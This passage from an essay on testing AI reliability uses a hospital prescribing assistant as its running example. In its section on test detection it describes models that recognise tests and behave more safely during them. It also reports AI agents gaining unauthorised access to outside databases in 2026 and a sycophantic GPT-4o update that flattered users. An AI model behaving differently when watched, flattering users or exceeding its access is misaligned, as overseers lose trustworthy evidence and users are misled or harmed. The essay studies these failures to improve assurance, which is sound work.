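- θ, the assessor's confidence before testing that they achieved it
- p, the failure rate that the assessor wants to rule out exceeding
- the lowest failure rate that is physically possible, since even perfect software can't prevent a tyre from bursting
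- n and k, the number of trials and the number of failures

The output is the lowest confidence in the claim that is consistent with these inputs. With no failures, it is:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The worst prior puts all of the assessor's confidence at exactly ε and all of the doubt at p. The system is then either only just as good as the developers hoped or only just bad enough to break the claim. This makes a bad system as likely as possible to complete the test without a failure.

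Zhao and colleagues apply this to Kalra and Paddock's question. Suppose the developers aimed for cars 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is 90% confident that they succeeded needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. The zero-failure rule requires 275 million, although its 95% has a different meaning.

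The same formula works for the hospital. Suppose the supplier aimed for 1 harmful draft in 100,000. The hospital needs about 19,000 clean drafts if it is 90% confident that the supplier succeeded, but about 74,000 if it is 50% confident, which is more than the zero-failure rule requires. CBI therefore saves work only if the hospital has good grounds for its initial confidence. Those grounds are harder to find for a large language model than for a simple backup brake.

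CBI also prevents testers from claiming too much. An assessor whose only defensible belief concerns ε can never claim a failure rate better than ε, however long the system runs without failure. Failures also increase the amount of testing needed. After a single death, an assessor with 90% initial confidence would need 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of about 4 deaths per billion miles. With either of two standard Bayesian priors, the assessor would need only about 1 billion.

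### When a clean record lowers confidence

All these calculations assume that one trial's result doesn't affect the probability of failure in the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended CBI for assessors who doubt this assumption. Their model adds the probability that one failure is followed immediately by another. If that probability is higher than the overall failure rate, failures tend to come in clusters. For example, a driverless car might make several mistakes in a row when driving conditions suddenly change.

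In one example, an assessor is 75% confident that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000. If the assessor is sure that the trials are independent, each successful trial increases confidence in the claim. If the assessor has some doubt about independence, confidence rises at first and then falls as more trials succeed without a failure.

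A very long run of successes may mean that the system is reliable, but it may also mean that the tests are too easy or that the person judging them is missing failures. More successes on the same kind of test can't rule out the last two explanations.

If the system might be free of faults, as a very simple nuclear protection system could be, confidence levels off instead of falling. For instance, if an assessor starts with 70% confidence that there are no faults and a 10% suspicion that failures cluster, the highest confidence they can be sure of reaching is about 87.5%. This exception doesn't apply to the hospital's assistant, because nobody could defend a belief that it is free of faults.

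Salako and Zhao also found cases where an assessor should be more confident after seeing a few failures than after seeing none. A few failures show that the tests are hard enough to cause them and that the judge can recognise them. If the hospital's pharmacists find nothing wrong in 60,000 drafts, the hospital should slip in some drafts with known errors to check whether the pharmacists notice them.

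### What a valid bound requires

The zero-failure rule gives a valid limit only if:

- the trials have the same mix of cases as real use
- the judge recognises every failure
- the trials are independent
- the system stays the same during the test and afterwards

**The mix of cases.** Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability can vary considerably from one user to another, and that testers can't infer its reliability in one environment from results in another. This is a serious problem for AI because developers often test models on question sets that were not designed to match a particular hospital's work. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the hospital's orders is for a newborn, and the assistant gets a tenth of these dangerously wrong. That makes 10 harmful drafts a year, twice the allowance, but a test without newborn orders would find none of them.

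The hospital can avoid this by drawing its test cases at random from its own recent orders. Even then, the result applies only while its patients and practices stay roughly the same.

If the pharmacists miss 1 harmful draft in 5 during the test, as they do in daily work, 60,000 apparently clean drafts support a limit of only 6.25 harmful drafts in 100,000. The hospital would need 75,000 to support its allowance. It can make this correction only if it knows the miss rate, and the correction can't allow for unlisted kinds of error that the pharmacists never recognise. The hospital could save time by using a second AI model to judge the drafts, but that model might overlook the same errors as the one that wrote them.

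The drafts may not all be independent trials, because many orders are almost identical, such as repeat prescriptions for the same patient. In an extreme case, the 60,000 drafts might consist of 6,000 groups of ten, with every draft in a group succeeding or failing together. The hospital would then have only 6,000 independent trials, enough to support a limit of 50 in 100,000. It can reduce this problem by testing only one order from each group, provided the sample still represents common orders in the right proportion.

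**An unchanged system.** Testers often change a system because it has failed. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, which could make the system worse by any amount. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. When a nuclear protection system fails a test, engineers typically repair it and begin a new series of tests.

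### Model updates

Suppose the supplier updates its model every three months while the hospital tests the assistant on live orders. Only 25,000 orders come in between updates, so even no failures would support a limit of only 12 in 100,000 for each version. If the hospital restarts its count with every update, it will never reach 60,000 orders.

Restarting may seem wasteful if the new version is almost certainly better. Zhao and colleagues worked out how much of the old evidence an assessor can keep. In their example, a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. The developer then releases a new version. How far the new version must drive depends on the assessor's confidence that it is no worse:

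| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

With 80% confidence, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the old one did. This apparent paradox arises because the assessor began with 90% confidence that the old version was 100 times safer than a human driver, but knows only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. A conservative calculation assumes the worst about whatever remains in doubt.

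The hospital would therefore need strong evidence about each update before applying the old version's test results to the new one. An update to a language model can change its answers to many kinds of question at once, which makes it hard to justify 99% confidence that the old results still hold. It would be better for the supplier to keep the old version available while the hospital runs the new one on 60,000 stored orders. Pharmacists could skip any draft that exactly matches one they have already approved. The hospital should not share the stored orders with the supplier, who might adjust the model to do well on them.

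Some developers have looked for a faster measure, such as how often a human driver has to take over from a self-driving car. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, used 51 months of Waymo's data to forecast these takeovers while the software was changing. They consider the forecasts useful for planning tests, but wrong and potentially dangerous as a measure of safety. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and become less likely to step in when they should.

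### Models that behave differently in tests

A test result is also weak evidence of how a model will behave in real use if the model can detect the test and behaves differently when it does. Even if the test cases matched the hospital's orders perfectly, the failure rate on the wards could differ from the rate in the test, and the zero-failure rule limits only the rate in the test.

Suppose the assistant recognises 90% of test cases, perhaps because the stored records have no recent timestamps, and always drafts those orders safely. Only the other 6,000 of the 60,000 drafts show how it behaves on the wards, and they support a limit of 50 in 100,000, ten times the allowance. If it recognises every test case, the test supports no limit, however long it is. This may happen without any intent to deceive, because a model has learned to respond more carefully to the tidy, complete records that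 testers tend to use.

The hospital can't fix this statistically, but it can make the test harder to distinguish from real work. The safest way is to use live orders. Doctors write the orders as usual, the assistant drafts its own versions in the background, and once the drafting is finished, pharmacists choose a random sample to check. The assistant therefore can't tell which drafts they will check. It could still behave differently if the hospital's software indicates that its drafts won't be used, so the background version should receive exactly the same instructions and data as the version the hospital plans to deploy.

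## Failure modes that nobody has listed

A statistical test doesn't require a list of failure modes. Salako and Zhao describe it as treating the software as a black box, so it counts failures whatever their cause. If the hospital's pharmacists check only whether each draft would seriously harm the patient, a clean test of 60,000 drafts supports the claim that harmful drafts of all kinds together stay within the allowance. That claim covers errors nobody has thought of, such as copying allergy notes from the previous patient's record.

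Statistical testing is a good answer to the worry that unlisted failures make a tolerance meaningless. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, say that it is the only kind of testing that supports direct estimates of reliability.

The reply works only for failures that could occur under the tested conditions and that the testers would have recognised, rather than mistaken for correct behaviour. Because the test only counts failures, it also doesn't limit how much harm a single failure can do.

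### Untested conditions and unrecognised failures

IEC 61508 has guidance on software that is proven in use. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, explains that nearly 500,000 hours without a failure would support a claim of 100,000 failure-free hours with 99% confidence. It argues that engineers can't relax the usual requirements, such as unchanged software and matching conditions, and just claim slightly less confidence, because software contains many points where a small change in input abruptly changes behaviour.

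A system's average accuracy can fall gradually even when the system fails completely on a few cases. In Lohn's tests of image classifiers, accuracy usually fell gradually as he altered the photographs, but this was an average over 1,000 photographs, so it does not rule out complete failure on some of them. If the hospital starts stocking a drug whose name resembles that of an older one, the assistant might confuse the two every time and handle everything else as well as before. A test from before the change would not have revealed this error.

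Testers can also observe a failure and mark it as a pass. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) reviews how software testers decide whether a result is correct. Some tools feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and report a failure when it crashes or hangs, so they can miss faults that only produce a wrong answer. Other tests treat the program's current behaviour as correct, so they detect later changes but not existing faults. The hospital would run the same risk if its pharmacists skipped any draft that matched one they had already approved, because a mistake they approved once would pass every later test.

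The standard used to judge outputs may be wrong. Ashmore notes that testing does not cover mistakes in the original requirements. Suppose the pharmacists judge drafts against a guideline that sets doses too high for patients over 80. The assistant follows the guideline, every draft passes, and the doses harm some patients. Testing 600,000 drafts instead of 60,000 wouldn't help, because the pharmacists would judge the extra ones against the same guideline.

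### Estimating the chance of an unseen type

Now suppose the pharmacists find 6 harmful drafts among the 60,000, each of a different type, and the supplier fixes all six faults. The assistant may look safe, but there is a simple way to estimate how much the test has not yet shown. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, was studying how to estimate the frequencies of animal species from a sample. He credited the central formula to Alan Turing. It implies that:

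chance that the next trial shows a new type ≈ n₁ / N

Here n₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and N is the number of trials. For the hospital, n₁ / N is 6 / 60,000, or 1 in 10,000. This means about 10 harmful drafts a year from types that nobody has seen, which is twice the allowance of 5.

We can see why the formula works by treating each of the 60,000 drafts in turn as the last one. That draft would have shown a new type only if no other draft in the sample had the same type. This is true of six drafts, so a new type would have come last in 6 of the 60,000 cases. Harmless drafts count as one very common type, so they don't add to the six.

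Fixing six faults achieves little when there are many rare ones. Suppose the assistant has 1,000 types of harmful error, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million per draft. Together they affect 1 draft in 10,000. A test of 60,000 drafts would reveal about six errors, almost certainly all of different types. Fixing those six types would leave 994, and the rate of harmful drafts would fall from 10 to 9.94 per 100,000.

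Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, give a reason to expect this pattern in language models. They argue that training a model to suppress its errors will always be imperfect because there are huge numbers of individually rare defects. This is a position paper and they don't measure the number, but the hospital could look for the pattern in its own results. The table shows three tests that each found 6 harmful drafts in 60,000:

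| What the pharmacists found | Types seen once | Estimated rate of unseen types |
|---|---|---|
| Six types, once each | 6 | 10 in 100,000 |
| Two types once each, and one type four times | 2 | 3.3 in 100,000 |
| One type, six times | 0 | 0 |

The last result is the most encouraging because a single repair might remove most of the problem. But an estimate of 0 doesn't prove that nothing remains, so the hospital would still need a clean test of the repaired assistant to claim that it was within its allowance.

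Software testers already use this estimate. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied it and related methods from ecology to automated testing, treating each kind of program behaviour as a species. He ran a popular testing tool on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates had reasonably low bias and high precision. These estimates describe what the tool would find next, which depends on how it generates inputs. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the same formula to user reports, so the result describes what the next user will encounter. Similarly, if the hospital samples its own orders, the estimate will describe what it will encounter in use.

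### What the estimate assumes

The sample must be random and the trials independent, as with the zero-failure rule. The estimate also needs several other things to be true.

The estimate assumes that the pharmacists sort errors into sensible types. If they label all six harmful drafts "wrong dose", no type appears exactly once and the estimate drops from 10 in 100,000 to 0. If they describe every error in great detail, almost every one becomes a new type. The hospital could put two errors in the same type when one repair would remove both, but with a large language model it may be hard to tell whether one repair would.

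The estimate assumes that the log records every occurrence of an error. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn against using public lists of software defects, where most defects appear once no matter how many people encountered them. This is partly why they tested their method on artificial data. In the hospital, a pharmacist might report an error the first time and correct later occurrences without reporting them. Most types of error would then appear only once in the log, and the estimate would be too high.

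**The repairs work and expose nothing new.** A defect can block users from reaching other defects. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that the hidden defects can't affect more people than the defect blocking them, so the estimate allows for them automatically. They limit this claim to the software in its current state, and it is reasonable when the blocking defect is also undiscovered. Suppose, however, that the assistant always stops with an error message when a child's weight is missing. Testers see this hundreds of times, so it adds nothing to n₁, the number of failure modes seen exactly once, and the supplier fixes it. The assistant then starts drafting orders for those children, and the test contains no information about how well it does so.

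**The estimate assumes the count is large enough.** Good notes that his results become more applicable as more types are seen exactly once, and 6 is a small number. If chance alone produced the 6, the long-run average for such a test could plausibly be from about 2 to 13. The rate of unseen types could then be about 4 to 22 in 100,000, so the hospital can't rule out that the repaired assistant is within its allowance.

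Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call the estimate an upper bound, but it is one only on average. If pᵢ is the probability of type i, the expected estimate exceeds the expected chance of a new type by:

Σ pᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻¹

On average, the estimated chance of a new defect is never too low, but the estimate from a single sample can be. In one of the paper's simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 25 trials, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance averaged 27.7%, yet the estimate was at or above the true chance in only 53% of samples. The paper suggests adding a margin for sampling error.

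*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) shows that no method can estimate the total probability of unseen types to within a given percentage of its true value for every distribution. Good's formula can do so when there are many rare types whose frequencies fall off slowly, but not when each type is rarer than the last by a constant factor. This limit matters less to the hospital because it only needs to know whether the probability is below 5 in 100,000. The estimate is most useful as a warning that the six repairs may not be enough. To show that the repaired assistant is within its allowance, the hospital should test it on 60,000 new drafts.

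### Rare failures that harm many people

Limiting how often failures happen doesn't limit how much harm they do. Suppose the assistant makes one serious mistake a year. If it is in one patient's order, it injures one patient, which the hospital has said it will tolerate. If it is in a standard order that staff copy for everyone having an operation, it could injure a thousand patients, but a test that counts mistakes would still record only one.

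A failure that happens once in 1,000 years and injures 1,000 patients adds an average of one injury a year, the same as a failure that injures one patient every year. The hospital could not expect to find the rarer failure by testing. Once in 1,000 years is 1 in 100 million orders. To show with 95% confidence that the failure is rarer than that, pharmacists would have to check 300 million drafts, or 3,000 years of orders, without finding it.

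The hospital also can't judge the severity of unseen failures from the ones it has seen. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge that their estimate treats a crash on the sign-in screen and a cosmetic glitch alike, and they suggest weighting defects by severity in future work. Weighting would help with known defects, but even if each of the six types in the hospital's test could injure only one patient, that would be weak evidence that the next type can't injure a thousand.

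Nuclear engineers choose the worst events they consider credible, such as the largest credible tsunami, and design the plant to withstand them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, think this approach could help with AI but expect difficulty choosing a set of events with adequate coverage. Any such set also misses some threats, either because the engineers dismissed them as not credible or because nobody thought of them. The hospital may do better to limit how many patients one mistake can affect.

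Small harms can also add up. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale. A slightly excessive dose of a common painkiller might not be a serious harm in any one order, so it would not count against the hospital's tolerance, even if the assistant recommended it for every patient.

### Why hazard analysis depends on a list

Engineers usually look for hazards before they test anything. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they divide a system into parts, list the ways each part can fail, and work out the effects. In fault tree analysis, they start with an unwanted event and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

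A fault tree's total leaves out any cause that the analysts didn't list. Suppose the hospital's analysts identify three causes of harmful drafts: wrong doses, wrong drugs and missed interactions. They estimate that these will produce 2, 1 and 1 harmful drafts a year, for a total of 4, which is within the allowance of 5. If copied allergy notes cause another 3, the true total is 7. Omitting that cause had the same effect on the total as giving it a probability of zero, even though the analysts never judged it to be unlikely.

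Khlaaf objects to using these techniques for AI at all. Engineers developed FMEA for hardware, where they know what each part should do and how often it wears out. It isn't meant to find problems that arise from the behaviour of the whole system. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues add in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) that engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates, but can't easily divide a neural network this way. The hospital could still apply FMEA to the steps around the model, such as retrieving the patient's record and displaying the draft, and might find the allergy error there.

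Safety analysis is hard even for conventional systems. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to check that a system met its safety requirements. They say the fault lies in the requirements, which can be wrong because the hazard analysis missed something. Their main example is the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. A faulty sensor is foreseeable, so an unlisted failure may be one that the analysts could have found with more care. Better methods can help with such failures.

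Several groups have published catalogues of AI risks, and using one is quicker than compiling a new list. However, Ziosi and colleagues report a warning that such catalogues can seem more complete than they are when they are based on little data. Databases of past AI incidents often rely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the incidents that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or most serious ones. Ziosi and colleagues treat how to identify events with no precedent as an open problem.

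### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

The car industry has a standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. ISO 21448 (2022) deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", for example when a working camera mistakes a white lorry for the sky. It divides driving scenarios according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The same division works for the hospital:

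| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The assistant misplaces a decimal point | The assistant drafts a routine repeat prescription |
| Unknown | After an update, the assistant copies another patient's allergy notes | The assistant handles an unusual order correctly, but nobody has tested it |

Developers make known hazardous scenarios safe by redesigning the system or restricting its use. They also search for unknown ones, for instance by driving on public roads or generating random situations in a simulator, and can then deal with any they find in the same way. The standard requires them to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but not to show that no unknown hazardous scenarios remain.

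Developers are unlikely to list every hazardous scenario, so they need some way to judge how many are left to find. One option is Good's formula, which uses the number of scenarios that appear only once in a random sample of driving. If the sample keeps producing such scenarios, the developers have probably missed many others. The number left can also change after the search ends, because an update to a deployed AI system may create new hazardous scenarios.

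### STPA and probabilistic risk assessment

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, looks for hazards in the way people and machines control each other. Analysts first state the losses they want to prevent. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, with the instructions each one gives and the feedback it receives. For every instruction, they ask how it could be unsafe:

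- a controller doesn't give it when it is needed
- a controller gives it when it is dangerous
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stops too soon or continues too long

In the hospital, the pharmacist's approval is one such instruction. The analysts would ask when approving a draft could be dangerous, and might realise that the pharmacist sees only the allergy notes that the assistant has copied into the draft. Each part then works as its designers intended, but the pharmacist can't catch a copying error. Analysts using an FMEA that treats the parts separately could easily miss this. But STPA still depends on the diagram. If the analysts forget that doctors can edit a draft after the pharmacist has approved it, they won't ask what could go wrong with the edits.

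Wisakanto and colleagues adapt probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers have used for spacecraft and nuclear power plants to estimate how likely each chain of events is and how much harm it would do. Assessors begin with a structured list of an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do, and use each item to think of possible hazards. They trace chains of events forwards from the system to the people affected and backwards from the harm to its possible causes. Because there is little data, they estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and write down their assumptions.

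This should produce a longer and better-documented list. Someone who disagrees with an estimate can see which assumption to challenge. But the method's final report card adds up only the risks that the assessors considered, so a low total may mean that the system is safe or that the assessors missed something. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that no current method can fully guarantee safety. They recommend leaving an ample margin for unforeseen risks, though it is hard to say how large that margin should be.

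### Comparing what two teams find

The hospital can roughly estimate how many hazards its analysts have missed by asking a second team to repeat the work. A fresh analysis found new hazards in the prescription-monitoring system that Bloomfield and Rushby cite.

Software engineers have borrowed a method from ecology, known as capture–recapture, that uses the overlap between independent inspectors. Suppose, with invented figures, that team A finds 20 hazards, team B finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. Team B found half of team A's hazards, so it probably finds about half of all hazards. Its own 15 would then be half of the total:

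20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The teams have found 25 different hazards between them, so about 5 remain. If only 3 hazards had appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 100, and the hospital would know that its list was far from complete.

The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. But both teams will find the obvious hazards, and analysts with the same training may overlook the same obscure ones. Both effects increase the overlap between the teams' findings and make the list look more complete than it is. The hospital should treat 30 as a minimum and choose a second team with a different background, such as ward nurses instead of more pharmacists.

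### What the 2026 agent incidents suggest about foresight

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs) reached computer systems outside their developers' tests. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists unauthorised access to outside databases among the things AI models have now done.

People had anticipated the general danger. Ziosi and colleagues note that rules for frontier AI already listed the ability to carry out cyberattacks as a source of risk. In 2025, Wisakanto and colleagues used an AI system gaining unauthorised access to sensitive information as an example of a risk to assess. They also warned that several AI systems together could behave in ways that are hard to predict from studying each alone. A 2025 hazard list could easily have included "the AI breaks into a computer system".

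The developers probably did not anticipate that their own tests would put outsiders at risk, since few companies would knowingly run a test that might break into someone else's computers. Ziosi and colleagues had found a gap of this kind in developers' safety policies, which concentrated on what models can do and tend to do, and paid less systematic attention to a model's tools and connections and the setting in which it runs. An agent can reach an outside system only if it has a route to it, so the danger came from the test's setting as well as from the model.

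The public hears only about incidents that someone noticed and disclosed, but these show that naming a type of harm is much easier than predicting where it will occur. The hospital's list will include "wrong dose", but its analysts may not consider that a test of the assistant could cause one. If the hospital runs the test on live orders and someone misconfigures the software, drafts meant to stay in the background could enter the real queue. The hospital should include the test in its hazard analysis before the test starts.

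## Failures that leave the system running

When the hospital's assistant stops working, staff notice and the outage counts as downtime. If it keeps producing drafts after something has gone wrong, the downtime record doesn't include the fault, and the harm depends heavily on how long the fault goes unnoticed.

### What downtime figures assume

Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, describe a processor that halts automatically when it fails, before the failure has any visible effect. In 1984, Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, listed the properties such a processor needs:

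- it halts instead of passing on a wrong result
- other processors can tell that it has halted
- part of its storage survives the failure, and other processors can read it

Another processor can then pick up the work from the stored data, without having to worry that the data are wrong.

Availability figures depend on the first two properties. If every failure visibly halts the system, downtime covers all the time users went without correct service. But when a system fails without halting, the time it spends giving wrong answers counts as time in service.

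Schneider warned that most real processors did not come close to this ideal, although many designs for reliable systems relied on it. He showed how to approximate the ideal more closely with several ordinary processors. To withstand one failure, two processors run the same program, and the system halts them if they try to store different results.

This works for a random failure such as a burnt-out circuit, but not for a flaw in the program, which both processors share. The hospital would have a similar problem if it ran two copies of its assistant and compared their drafts. The comparison might catch an occasional slip, but it would miss any error both copies made.

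### Arbitrary faults and voting

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) made no assumption about how a faulty computer behaves. It might stop, give wrong answers, or send different answers to different machines. Engineers call faults of this unrestricted kind Byzantine faults, after the paper's story of generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors.

A system whose machines exchange ordinary, unsigned messages needs at least 3m + 1 machines to withstand m faulty ones, or four to withstand a single fault. Engineers often avoid this requirement by assuming that a computer may fail to respond but will never respond incorrectly. Lamport and colleagues say that engineers cannot assume this when a system must be extremely reliable.

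Running four copies of the hospital's assistant and having them vote helps only when most of the copies are right. If the model has learned a wrong dose for a new drug, all four may give that dose. Methods for handling Byzantine faults ensure that working machines use the same input, but not that the input is correct. If a patient's record contains the wrong weight, every copy will calculate from that weight.

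### Faults that users see and monitors miss

*Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes incidents at Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. In a gray failure, at least one user sees a problem with a system while the system's own monitoring shows it as healthy. Huang and colleagues believe from experience that gray failures are behind most cloud incidents.

Many monitors rely on heartbeats, signals that a component sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. In some incidents at Azure, a customer's virtual machine lost its outside network connection, for example because of a faulty driver. The heartbeats travelled by a separate internal route, so the monitor kept receiving them. Recovery began only when a customer complained.

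Spare equipment can make such failures worse. If a network switch stops, the network sends data through another one, but it usually doesn't do this when a switch silently loses some of the data. Suppose a request must reach m servers through a network with n central switches, each equally likely to carry any message. The chance that the request uses the faulty switch at least once is:

1 − ((n − 1)/n)ᵐ

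With 4 switches and 20 servers, this is 99.7%, so one faulty switch can delay almost every request. Adding switches makes it more likely that at least one of them is faulty.

Huang and colleagues classify a system's condition by who sees a problem:

| | Users see no problem | Users see a problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor shows no problem** | Working, or a hidden fault | Gray failure |
| **Monitor shows a problem** | Early warning or false alarm | Crash or fail-stop failure |

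A wrong dose that looks normal to everyone falls in the same cell as a working system, even though it can kill a hospital patient. This grouping makes sense for a cloud service, where a fault that no customer notices usually does little damage.

Gray failures in cloud systems also tend to get worse until the system crashes, which alerts everyone. This happens, for example, when a program gradually uses up all the memory. Recommending wrong doses doesn't cause an assistant to crash, so there is no crash to alert anyone to the errors.

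### Harm until detection

For a silent failure, the useful counterpart to downtime is the amount of harm that gets through before someone recognises the fault:

harm = uses per day × share spoiled × share passing later checks × detection time in days

The hospital's assistant drafts 100,000 orders a year, or about 274 a day. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fault makes 0.5% of the drafts seriously harmful, or about 1.37 a day. The pharmacist misses 1 in 5 of these, so about 0.27 harmful orders a day reach patients. In under 4 days, the fault uses up the hospital's tolerance of 1 harmful order a year. If nobody notices the fault for 30 days, about 8 harmful orders reach patients, while availability stays at 100%.

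The same formula gives the time the hospital has to detect faults of different sizes:

| Share of drafts spoiled | Time until the yearly tolerance is used up |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8.8 hours |
| 0.5% | 3.7 days |
| 0.05% | 37 days |
| 0.005% | 1 year |

The last row is the hospital's usual allowance of 5 harmful drafts in 100,000. Staff are likely to notice a fault that spoils 1 draft in 20, but they would have to notice it within a working day. They would have longer to find a fault that spoils fewer drafts, but it would also be harder to see.

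These times assume that staff stop the assistant as soon as they recognise the fault. If they first spend two days confirming it, the detection time increases by two days.

In the example with a 0.5% fault, the pharmacists would reject about 1.1 seriously harmful drafts a day, compared with about 4 a year normally, so anyone looking at the combined log should notice within days. But if 20 pharmacists share the work equally, each would reject one only about every 18 days and might take it for a one-off. Huang and colleagues recommend pooling observations because each part of a large system has only some of the evidence.

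Pooling can't help if the pharmacists don't recognise the error at all. If the assistant copies the wrong patient's allergy notes and the pharmacists see only the copied notes, every harmful draft may pass. About 41 harmful orders would then reach patients in 30 days, and the log of rejections would not change.

### Anthropic's faults in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that worsened answers from Claude models for about a month. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's systems began sending about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to the company's traffic distribution caused more requests to be misdirected. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on 18 September.

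The fault affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some had a much worse experience than others because their follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

Two more faults began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and on 2 September Anthropic reversed the change that caused it. The other involved a compiler, a program that translates software into machine instructions, and sometimes excluded the most likely next word from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this flaw until engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

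Users started complaining in early August, but their complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic opened its investigation only in late August. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. Anthropic promised to develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems customers use.

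Similar problems occurred the next spring. The Decoder reports that on 4 March 2026 the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort because some users were waiting too long for answers. Internal tests had shown only slightly worse results, but users complained, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. A fault in how the program stored earlier work lasted from 26 March to 10 April. From 16 to 20 April, a new instruction to write less also made it worse at programming.

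Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but again found them hard to tell from normal variation. At first, neither its tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. According to InfoQ (2026), staff were using different versions from the public, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% fall in quality caused by changed instructions. In an independent analysis of 6,852 session files, Stella Laurenzo found that Claude had become quicker to edit code and less likely to research it first. Anthropic's report did not confirm all her claims, but it described similar symptoms.

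The 2025 promises therefore did not prevent another slow detection. However, the 2025 faults were accidents, whereas the March 2026 change was deliberate and had a larger downside than expected. Neither account includes an estimate of how much harm the worse answers did, so the formula can't convert these detection times into harm.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

A fault can also improve the measurements people use to look for it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users and also encouraged anger and impulsive actions.

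OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, it had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI responded faster than Anthropic, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a few days could expose a very large number of people.

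Before the release, the update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but its release process did not test for it. The company gave more weight to the users' favourable results than to the experts' doubts, which it later called the wrong decision.

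The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals. OpenAI thinks this probably contributed to the problem, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. A longer trial with more users might only have strengthened the mistaken conclusion, since they were rating how much they liked the answers. The hospital could make the same mistake if it asked doctors to rate the assistant's drafts. An assistant that always agreed with the doctor's first choice might score well while becoming less useful for catching the doctor's errors.

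The two companies' accounts show how long some silent failures lasted, but not how common such failures are.

### Changing inputs and updates

Anthropic and OpenAI could trace their faults to changes made on particular days. In a gradual failure, there may be no such day. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of the hospital's orders are for patients with kidney disease. The assistant produces 32 harmful drafts per 100,000 orders for these patients and 2 per 100,000 for everyone else. Together these make 5 harmful drafts a year:

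10,000 × 0.00032 + 90,000 × 0.00002 = 3.2 + 1.8 = 5

If the share of patients with kidney disease slowly rises to 20%, the total becomes 6.4 + 1.6 = 8. The hospital would then exceed its allowance, even though the model has not changed and is no worse for either group. It would see the cause only if it recorded each group's results separately.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, notes that a model that keeps learning in use could adapt to changes like this. But assessors would have to show that every change the model might make to its behaviour is safe, which Adelard thinks is probably infeasible in most cases. Its analysis therefore mostly assumes a model that stops learning before deployment.

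A fixed model avoids that problem, but it becomes less suitable as patients, drugs and treatment guidelines change, and each update to correct this needs new testing.

### When people check less well

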